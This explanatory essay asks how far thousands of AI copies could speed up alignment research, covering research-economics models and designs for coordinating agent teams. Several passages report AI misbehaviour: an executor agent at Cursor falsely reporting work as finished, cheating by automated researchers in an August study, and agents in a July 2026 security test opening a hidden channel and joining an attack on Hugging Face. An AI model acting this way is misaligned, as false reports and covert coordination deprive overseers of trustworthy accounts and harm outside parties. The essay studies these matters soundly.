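The agents did the engineering with little help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, quickly abandoned the hypotheses and built their papers around negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after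 five.

More time and money would probably not have helped, since the agents did not use all they had. One spent just over a third of its budget for model use and the other about 40%. They could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. Its reports listed many of the faults that the human experts later found, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours.

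Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. But the AI reviewers raised similar objections, so human bias is less likely to explain the whole result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests, the persona or table test, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. These results describe agents as of mid-2026, and the team plans to try newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

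The main test in the Princeton-led study used the same model that did so well in the August alignment study. The alignment study had teams of copies working with software built for the job, while the Princeton-led study had a single lead agent with general-purpose tools. The biggest difference was probably the feedback. In the alignment study, a copy learnt soon after each training run whether its latest method was better than the last. The agents in the Princeton-led study got pages of criticism and had to decide for themselves what mattered and whether to start again.

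### What the hours can be spent on

None of these experiments shows how progress grows with team size, because nobody ran the same problem with different numbers of copies. The nearest evidence comes from a run in which Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum. Five copies working on sycophancy closed 17% of the gap without the forum and 23% with it, but repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than that.

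Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But the 800 hours in their experiment would come to only 48 minutes each if shared among 1,000 copies, and a single training run could take up to two hours. Many copies would have to start before any had a result to learn from.

A thousand copies working for six months would put in 4.4 million hours, enough for 5,500 experiments the size of the one in April. At April's price of $22 an hour, they would cost about $97 million, which a large AI company could afford. The company would also need thousands of problems with a reliable score. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because results on it can be scored reliably, and says most alignment problems are much less neat. The August team depended on public tests that other researchers had built, and inspected about 25 questions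 and 25 model answers from each test by hand before accepting it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main limit on alignment research once AI systems can propose and run the experiments.

Anthropic's account also lacks outside confirmation. The company has published the code for both of its studies, so other groups can repeat them, but on 23 November 2026 its page on the August study mentioned no replication or follow-up. So far, the evidence that copies can turn hours of work into alignment progress comes from teams working with Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the August study, the team also used Claude to catch the cheating and to run and grade the Petri audits.

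## Why a thousand copies do not make research a thousand times faster

We can't tell from the experiments with automated researchers how much more a thousand copies would achieve than ten. Economists have long studied how much faster a technology improves when more human researchers work on it. In many of their estimates, progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers, for reasons that also apply to copies of a model.

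Suppose a developer wants to stop its models from leaving their plans out of their chain of thought, and puts 1,000 copies of an AI researcher on the problem instead of one. Some copies will try the same fix at the same time, and the repeated attempts add little. Economists call this duplication, or "stepping on toes", and it gets worse as more copies work at once.

The copies will also find the easiest fixes early, and each remaining fix will take more work. A single researcher working long enough would have the same problem, because the difficulty depends on how much people have already discovered, not on how many are looking.

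Some steps also have to wait for others. Researchers can't fix a weakness until a test has exposed it, or check whether the fix survives further training until they have made it. A thousand copies take as long as one to get through a chain like that.

All of these slow progress, so they are easy to confuse. In one of Chen and colleagues' week-long searches, for example, progress stalled while the number of copies stayed the same, so adding copies can't have caused the stall.

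### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put duplication and the growing difficulty of finding ideas into one equation, which economists still use:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured in practice by how good a technology has become, and dA/dt is how fast A grows. L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplication, and φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones.

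If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, and a thousand times as many make progress about 32 times as fast (1,000^0.5). The speedup is about 178 times if λ is 0.75, and about 16 times if λ is 0.4.

In the corrected version of Finnveden's scenario, a month's use of the developer's chips supplies 83 years of the alignment field's labour, 1,000 times what the field supplies in a month. Six months at that rate would produce 89 field-years of progress if λ is 0.75, 16 if it is 0.5, and 8 if it is 0.4. The copies would need a λ of at least 0.53 to make 20 field-years of progress in six months.

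The other exponent, φ, is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder and positive if it makes the next one easier, for example by providing better tools. If φ is −1, research goes half as fast once the stock of ideas has doubled. If φ is 0.5, it goes about 1.4 times as fast.

In this equation φ has no effect on the number of field-years, because ideas get harder to find for people and copies alike. Suppose today's field would add 5% to the stock of ideas in its first year, and φ is −1. The stock would be 61% larger after 16 years, and copies working 32 times as fast as the field would get there in six months. If ideas did not get harder to find, the same 16 years of research would enlarge the stock by 80%. φ therefore matters a great deal for whether 16 years of research is enough to solve the problem, and λ determines whether the copies can do that much research in the window.

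### Estimates of λ

λ is hard to measure separately from φ. In most technologies, both the number of researchers and the quality of the technology have grown fairly steadily. Dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of research effort gives λ ÷ (1 − φ), the combined return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this method to AI, with research effort measured as a mixture of people and chips. But many pairs of values give the same ratio. If the ratio is 0.25, λ could be 1 and φ −3, or λ could be 0.5 and φ −1. Both pairs fit steady growth equally well, but if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, research would at first go 1,000 times as fast under the first pair and about 32 times as fast under the second.

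Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to separate the two using American data on productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9. They could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Productivity and research had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data contained about as much information on λ as three independent observations.

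A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older studies' estimates of what appears to be the same exponent, several of them based on patents. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85, so a thousandfold increase in labour would make research between 2 and about 350 times faster. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 review of many such studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

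Estimates for software are no better. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another, and both are assumptions. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40, averaged from an earlier study of three subfields by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Taken literally, 1.40 means that a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research almost 16,000 times, as if each added researcher made the others more productive.

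Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give several reasons not to rely on that prediction. Computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so the estimate may attribute to researchers some gains that came from more chips. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which may leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Economists have also mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, which is a poor guide to a thousandfold increase.

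Nobody can yet fit the equation to alignment research, because the field has no agreed measure of its stock of ideas. A λ between 0.4 and 0.75 is a reasonable guess, but the true value could easily be outside that range. λ may also fall as the number of workers grows. In one model that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes, AI researchers do the easily divided tasks first, and each further increase in their number helps less.

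An experiment could settle some of this. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Anthropic's August study could be adapted to do this for alignment, with groups of 5, 50 and 500 copies each working on sycophancy for 48 hours.

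### Steps that have to wait

In Jones's equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ is above zero. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

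Amdahl's law describes a ceiling of this kind. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors, but it applies to any divided work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and ten of those weeks are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand researchers could divide the other 90 weeks of work among themselves and finish it in less than a day. The sequential steps would still take ten weeks, so the project would go about 9.9 times as fast. With a million researchers, it would still go less than ten times as fast.

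The length of the chain is the problem's serial depth. Amdahl's law assumes that workers divide the rest of the work perfectly and never duplicate it, while λ describes what they lose by getting in each other's way. The table compares the two.

| Workers | Speed-up if λ is 0.5 and nothing has to wait | Speed-up if 10% of the work is serial and nobody duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
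| 1,000 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Real projects have both duplicated work and serial steps. Duplication limits the speedup more with ten workers, but serial steps limit it more with a thousand. If 10% of the work is serial and λ is 0.5 for the rest, a thousand workers finish 7.8 times as fast as one.

A team can sometimes shorten the chain. An accurate simulator, for example, would let Trammell's engineers test many changes to the factory at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology, and thinks they improved fast enough in the past that research was limited mainly by a shortage of researchers. If he is right, historical estimates of λ are little help in finding the ceiling, because research rarely reached it.

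### The argument that alignment needs serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has long argued that the hardest alignment work is serial. He illustrates this with an imaginary version of the problem that needs 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can split. The project therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it.

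By this argument, the serial part is finding the right concepts. Soares points to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts either could have happened without somebody spending years alone rethinking the subject. He also thinks fields often build up around slightly wrong ideas, until a younger generation learns enough from them to see the problem differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a large field will not finish in five years.

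Soares adds that talented alignment researchers do not "stack". A newcomer with a strong vision usually starts a separate line of work, so four times as many people don't finish any one line in a quarter of the time, though they do raise the chance that one of the lines is right.

His examples are mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be unusually serial. Engineering work can often be split among many people, and Soares agrees that alignment could use many more people once somebody has worked out what a solution would look like. The disagreement is over how much of today's alignment research has reached that stage. Training a model to resist prompt injections probably has, since a team can define the failure and measure it, but working out what it means for a model to have an aim probably has not.

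Copies of a model that think faster than people would speed up serial work as well as add researchers. Twenty-five working years is about 50,000 hours. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person and never stops would finish that much work in about six weeks, and four such copies could do Soares's four serial pieces at once. To finish within six months, a copy would need to think roughly 11 times as fast as a person.

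Extra speed also avoids the loss from duplication. In Finnveden's scenario, the thousandfold increase in labour consists of about 46 times as many researchers as the field has, each working about 22 times as many hours. If λ is 0.5 and applies only to the number of researchers, effective labour rises about 147-fold. Six months would then produce 73 field-years of research, compared with 16 if λ applied to the whole thousandfold increase.

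Current models are much slower. At twice human speed, the top of the range for GPT-5, a 25-year piece would take nearly three years of continuous work, and at the bottom of the range it would take 28 years.

Thinking faster also doesn't shorten a training run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considers a company that replaces each employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It concludes that the company would have 900 times the labour but would probably still have to wait for experiments.

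Even on pure theory, a copy has to use its time well. The agents in the Princeton-led study had resources to spare but stuck to their early approach. A copy that thinks for 25 years without questioning its first idea has not done what Soares's theorists did. A developer can start a fresh copy that has not seen the old approach, which may help, but the new copy will have the same weights and may well make the same first choice.

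### A parameter sweep, a theorem and a new research agenda

How much extra copies help depends on the problem. A parameter sweep, which tries many settings of the same experiment, can be split almost perfectly across chips. Suppose a team wants to test 1,000 combinations of settings for a training method, and each test takes 30 minutes on one chip. One chip would need three weeks, and a thousand chips would need half an hour. A single copy can write the script that starts all the tests, so more copies or faster ones would make little difference. If the team instead runs ten rounds of 100 tests and uses the results of each round to plan the next, the sweep takes five hours, even with a thousand chips.

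Proving theorems is a better use for fast copies, since one copy can work through a long proof alone once it has the right approach. Extra copies help most in the search for that approach. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it within a month, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will. But if they all start with the same wrong approach, their chance is no better than one copy's.

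A new research agenda might begin with the question of how to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. Somebody has to define what counts as pursuing such an aim, find cases where the definition fails, and revise it, perhaps many times. A fast copy can do much of that thinking, and a thousand copies can look for failures of the same definition. But some failures show up only in trained models, and somebody has to judge whether a new definition is better or only fits the last example. Soares's argument is strongest on this kind of problem, and the extra speed is hardest to use there.

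### Slow corporations

The doubts about copies concern what happens as labour increases. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, approach the question by asking what would happen if a company had less of it. They compare three imaginary companies, which have these resources according to the full table in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*:

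| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

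AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person. The companies have different numbers of chips so that each can use the same total amount of computing.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but adds far more staff, so he expects a gain of at least 10 times and guesses about 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the benefits of better, faster labour run out at about the level of today's AI companies.

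There are reasons SlowCorp might lose more than AutomatedCorp gains. The best researchers may matter much more than the median ones, and SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp mainly improves the rest. Starting a project also takes time, which matters more in a week than in a year. And a company that already balances its spending on people and chips may lose a lot from having less of either but gain little from having more, as a farm with plenty of water gains little from extra rain. Greenblatt answers with a story about aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and run companies like SlowCorp. They could use the same objections to argue, wrongly, that companies like ours would gain little from being faster.

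Greenblatt and Lifland allow for duplication by assuming that λ is about 0.7 when staff grow from 800 to 4,000, and only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. Each increase then multiplies progress by a little over three. Of AutomatedCorp's 20-fold gain, better staff and 50 times as much thinking time therefore account for a factor of only about six. Although the comparison is an argument for large speed-ups, it gives AutomatedCorp 20 times the progress for 2,500 times the working hours. A single exponent of 0.38 applied to all the labour would produce the same result.

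The figures of 10 and 20 are guesses about the algorithms that make AI more capable, so they are weak evidence about alignment. The comparison makes a sudden ceiling at human speed look less likely, but it assumes that the copies' ideas are as varied as a human team's.

### Do copies duplicate more than people do?

Copies of today's models probably duplicate more work than human researchers do when nobody coordinates them, because they share the same weights and tend to favour the same ideas. Trammell thinks these copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

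The loss depends on how strongly the copies prefer the same idea. Suppose a problem has 100 promising approaches, and a hundred people each choose one at random. On average they will try about 63 of them. If a hundred copies each have a 50% chance of choosing the same favourite, and otherwise choose at random, they will try about 40. If somebody assigns each copy a different approach, they will try all 100.

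However, assigning copies different approaches helps only with approaches that somebody has already thought of. If all the copies share a blind spot, the approach they need may never be proposed. Anthropic's results were also mixed. Varied starting points seemed to help in April but made no lasting difference in the larger August test.

People duplicate each other's work too, especially when rival companies keep their results secret. Copies can read each other's notes immediately, which may partly make up for how similarly they think.

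A developer could also mix models from different companies. Their errors and the ideas they tend to propose should overlap less than those of identical copies, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may still share some blind spots. There is little evidence on how much of the lost speed a mixture would recover. The developer would also have to let a rival's model work on its alignment research, which it may not want to do during a race.

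Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of copies more varied than human teams by training copies further in different ways. Within a six-month window, that training would compete with the alignment experiments for chips.

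## Coordinating thousands of AI agents on one research program

Giving each copy a different approach cuts duplication, but somebody has to list the approaches and assign them. Suppose 5,000 agents are building a probe that detects when a model is lying. Somebody has to split the program into tasks, such as collecting examples of lies, training probes and testing them on new models, and assign those tasks to agents. An agent that finds a fault in the examples has to tell everyone who trained a probe on them. If two agents change the same training code, somebody has to merge their versions. If two agents get opposite results when they test the probe on a larger model, somebody has to find out why before others build on either result. Somebody also has to notice when an approach stops producing results and move its agents to other work.

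People in a small lab settle most of this by talking to each other, which gets expensive quickly as a group grows.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the existing workers have to teach the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many workers make about a hundred times as many pairs. If everyone except the person at the top reports to exactly one manager, the group needs only n − 1 lines of communication.

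| Agents | Links if everyone talks to everyone | Links if everyone reports to one manager |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 4,999 |

If each of 5,000 agents sent every other agent one 100-token message a day, each agent would have to read 500,000 tokens a day. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is about twice the text a person's thoughts would fill in a working day.

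Copies of a model avoid part of the overhead Brooks described because they already know how to program, but they still have to learn the project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an Anthropic experiment in which each new session of Claude started with no knowledge of the work so far and spent significant time orienting itself. He told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files for later sessions.

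### Managers, forums and shared records

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes between who may send messages to whom and who decides what happens next. A label such as "hierarchy" can describe either one. For example, agents that all read the same forum may take orders from one manager, or each may choose its own work.

The simplest design has one manager. It divides the goal into tasks, gives each worker a task, reads the results and decides what to do next. The workers never talk to each other, so there are few communication links, but all of them lead to the manager. If each worker sends a 1,000-token report every hour, the reports from 128 workers fill a 128,000-token request. With 5,000 workers, the manager would receive 5 million tokens an hour.

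Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had trouble coordinating much smaller groups of agents. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes his team's attempt to build a web browser with a group of agents under one "executor", which planned the work, started the workers, reviewed their code and merged it. The executor began to pause at random, do the work itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks and report that it had finished when it hadn't. In an earlier version, a separate agent wrote the whole plan in advance, but the group could then move only as fast as its slowest worker.

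Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) point out in *A Society of Researchers* that a supervisor who decides what every other agent does next has to know in advance which questions will prove productive, and in research nobody knows that.

Lin's team moved to layers of managers. A planner at the top splits the project and gives each part to another planner, which may split it again. Workers at the bottom each take one task, work on their own copy of the code, and send back a report that includes any doubts and unexpected findings. No manager has to read everything, but each layer summarises what it passes on. If each manager oversees about 20 others, 5,000 agents need three layers of managers. A finding may then go through six handovers, three up and three down, to reach a worker in another branch. If each handover keeps 90% of the detail, just over half of it arrives. Planners in different branches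 can also design the same component without knowing it, which happened repeatedly at Cursor.

Layers don't help if all the work still has to pass through one agent. Lin's team added an "integrator" to check and merge everything, but removed it after hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it. They also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. They accepted a small, steady error rate and suggested a clean-up before release. Tolerating errors is riskier in research, where a fault in a shared dataset may change everyone's results without causing a visible failure.

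Other designs have no manager. Agents post results on a shared forum, often with a leaderboard, and choose their own next step, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did in teams of 5 to 12. If 5,000 agents each post a 500-token summary a day, the forum grows by 2.5 million tokens a day, about 20 times what fits in a 128,000-token request. Most agents will therefore read only the top of the leaderboard and copy what is there. Asaria and colleagues cite research showing that communities tend to settle early on one answer, sometimes the wrong one, when they share every result immediately.

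Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose every method is equally good, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 attempts will look about 5 points better than it is, and the best of 10,000 will look almost 8 points better.

Agents without a manager may also avoid the difficult work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor's agents first coordinated through a shared file, where each claimed a task and locked the file while it wrote. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

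A shared store of verified findings is meant to let agents look up what bears on their own tasks instead of reading everything. *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) describes such a store as a graph that links methods to the tests run on them and to their known weaknesses. Each new entry stays unverified until an experiment supports it or several agents reach it independently. An agent that fails to reproduce a reported result flags the entry. The store also records failed searches so that agents don't repeat them.

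The reliability of the shared store of findings depends on how well the agents check its entries. If findings arrive faster than agents can check them, other agents must either wait or build on results that may be wrong. A false entry will mislead every agent that looks it up. Agreement between copies with the same weights is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who think differently.

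### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of these designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave one agent or a small team the same tasks, tools and total budget. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a central manager, debated with each other, or did both. The researchers ran 260 combinations of team design, AI model and task set. The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each task set, and how much better or worse the best and worst team designs did, as a percentage of that rate.

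| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. They did much better on financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third studies its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the stone in the right squares and finish in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, then used up its budget on messages between them.

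Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. It comes mainly from one term in a statistical model, and that term stops being significant once the researchers allow for having only six sets of tasks. Single agents also succeeded far less than 45% of the time on the command-line tasks, yet teams gained almost nothing there. The results are better evidence that a task's structure affects how much extra agents help. The researchers' model picked the best design for 87% of held-out cases, but it predicted success rates poorly on kinds of task it had not seen, which would include alignment research.

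They also found that the number of turns a team needed to reach an answer grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large enough team would more than triple the turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns, and the fitted curve gives 157 for a team of ten. In a separate test on teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents under a central manager.

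Extending these curves to thousands of agents would be a mistake because the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per task, so almost every message took the place of some thinking. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour's work in METR's tests, and an agent with that many tokens has enough to both think and write a report.

Agents that worked separately made the most mistakes, because nobody checked their answers. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the runs that errors made while working on tasks grew 17-fold in these teams, compared with 4-fold under a central manager. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

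The researchers also tried combining different models, which might make a team's ideas more varied. Across 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a central manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. Most of the mixtures combined strong and weak models, so the test provides little evidence about mixing equally strong models from different companies.

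Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. One would expect a fall when more agents share a fixed job, but the rise means that total use was growing faster than the number of agents. Wu and colleagues measured tokens in these runs, not the quality of the software or how quickly the team finished. They then followed Brooks's advice and built a team with specialised roles and a coordinator. It produced work of similar quality to other systems for a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

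### Building software with up to 2,000 agents

Software companies have run far larger groups. The smallest of these was Carlini's, which had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and no manager. He asked for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file into a shared folder, did the work, and merged its changes with the other agents'. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

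At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler he knew to be correct, compile most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the result worked, the files Claude's compiler had handled were not the problem. If it failed, the agents could narrow down which of those files caused the failure. Different agents could then look for different bugs.

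Alignment researchers rarely have anything like GCC. If a probe for lying gives a surprising result, they can't swap in an established one to find out which part is wrong. Carlini also stresses that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Many people had also written C compilers before. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, a leading compiler designer, who found the agents' compiler closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler.

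Cursor's browser project was much larger. Lin told the blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at its peak. They worked for a week, made about 1,000 changes an hour at their fastest, and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin never intended the browser for outside use and expected faults. An early version settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames his own instructions, which the agents followed faithfully. In a research program, a badly chosen question would similarly lead thousands of agents in the wrong direction at great speed.

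In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin later tested whether better coordination makes a difference by comparing an old and a new version of Cursor's system on the same task, with the same models and the same amount of time. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code, its tests or the internet. Lin then graded the results on a test suite of millions of queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

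The two systems differed more in how they worked. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one, and built three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. Lin paused it before the two-hour mark. More than 70,000 of its agents' edits had collided, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours under the new system.

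In the new system, planners have to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts between workers. An agent may change a core part of the design if it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error can read the comment and update its work. Lin changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The results also come from a company that sells this kind of software.

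Research has no compiler to flag work that a changed definition has broken. If an agent changes the definition of a lie halfway through a research program, the probes that other agents trained on the old definition will still run and produce scores. Somebody has to record which results depended on the old definition and redo them with the new one.

### A society of research agents

Asaria and colleagues at Transformer Lab have tried to coordinate research itself at this scale. They copied the way human science distributes money. A person called the mayor announces a question, a budget and a deadline. A few hundred lead agents, each with a lasting memory and a record of past work, decide whether to propose a project or to decline and explain why. Three other agents score each proposal separately, one on its method, one on its value and one on its boldness. The best proposals get compute, and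 each successful lead directs about a hundred agents. Other leads, called skeptics, compete for funds to repeat or refute results, and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Everyone sees the results only at periodic conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone knows which one is ahead.

About 10,000 agents have done research in this society in total, though far fewer may have worked at any one time. The leads had written about 150 proposals, and a few tens of these had become projects.

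The mayor asked only for better ways to do pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. The society converged on growing a large model from a smaller one that had already been trained. One group found a small gain, but its paper left open whether to count the compute used to train the small model. Another group rebuilt the whole experiment, included that compute, and reported that growing the model reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor issued a new call to settle it.

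The group that rebuilt the experiment also prepared the training text again, and its ordinary model performed quite differently from the earlier group's. Such differences make it hard to tell whether two groups disagree about an idea or only tested it under different conditions. If every group used the same data and code, their results would be easier to compare, but a hidden fault in either could affect all of them.

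Proposals can still overwhelm the society because agents can write them with almost no effort. One small call for proposals attracted close to a hundred. Asaria and colleagues are considering charging applicants or limiting the number of proposals from each group. They have not yet compared their society with a single manager or an unorganised crowd given the same compute, and no outside researcher has reviewed its papers. They do cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of 16 independent agents with the same budget.

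Agents can also organise themselves in unwanted ways. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test found a hidden way to exchange messages, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its investigation in August. According to Asaria and colleagues, the agents soon had a main task assigner, recruiters and rules for vetoing plans. A developer that gives thousands of alignment agents a shared channel therefore has to monitor how they use it, especially if the developer is not yet sure it can trust them.

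### An example with 5,000 agents

Suppose a developer puts 5,000 agents on one interpretability program for six months to find out what happens inside a model when it lies and to build a monitor that detects lying. The agents share a feature dictionary, which breaks the model's internal activity into 400,000 patterns called features. One feature might be active when the model writes about chemistry, and another when it contradicts something it said earlier.

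One agent leads the program, with 20 area leads under it. Each area lead oversees 20 teams of ten, and the remaining 979 agents repeat other agents' experiments, merge code and maintain a store of verified findings. If the members of each team all talk to one another, the teams and their leads have about 18,400 communication links, compared with 12.5 million if all 5,000 agents talked to each other.

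The program begins with a task that needs almost no coordination. Each agent in a team takes 100 features, describes what each one responds to, and switches it off to see whether the model still lies. If each feature takes 15 minutes, the teams finish in 25 hours. Ten times as many agents would finish in 2.5 hours.

Next, the teams have to explain how groups of features produce a lie, and this work is hard to divide among them. Several teams may propose the same explanation, so each area lead has to compare proposals before the teams start work. Suppose each of the 400 teams then completes one claim a day, and reading the evidence for a claim takes ten minutes. If the program lead read all the evidence, it would get through 144 claims a day, and the queue would grow by 256 a day. After a month, 7,680 claims would be waiting, which would take 53 days to read.

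If each area lead reads only the 20 claims from its own teams, it needs a little over three hours a day. It can then send the two most important claims to the program lead, which can read all 40 it receives in under seven hours. This eliminates the queue, but no agent reads every claim. One area may accept that a feature causes the model to lie, while another finds that the same feature is active whenever the model writes fiction. Unless both claims reach the program lead, or an agent notices the conflict in the shared store, teams in both areas will keep building on them.

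When the conflict is found, the cause may be that the dictionary has combined two different patterns into one feature. The program then needs a new dictionary. Suppose it takes two days to train, and the agents need another day to describe its features and repeat the accepted experiments. If the agents also need a week to find the faults in each version, the program gets through about 18 versions in six months. More agents might find the faults sooner, but even if they found them immediately, the three-day cycle would allow only about 60 versions. There will be fewer if a person has to approve each new dictionary.

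While they wait, the teams can keep testing claims under the old dictionary, though they may have to redo the work. The developer could also split the program in half and give each half its own dictionary. A claim that holds under both is less likely to be an artefact of the dictionary, but the developer would have to train every version twice, and each half would have only 2,500 agents.

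## Whether more thinking can replace compute

The 5,000 interpretability agents in that example train a new feature dictionary about every ten days. Another 5,000 agents would bring more ideas, but running them would leave fewer chips for training.

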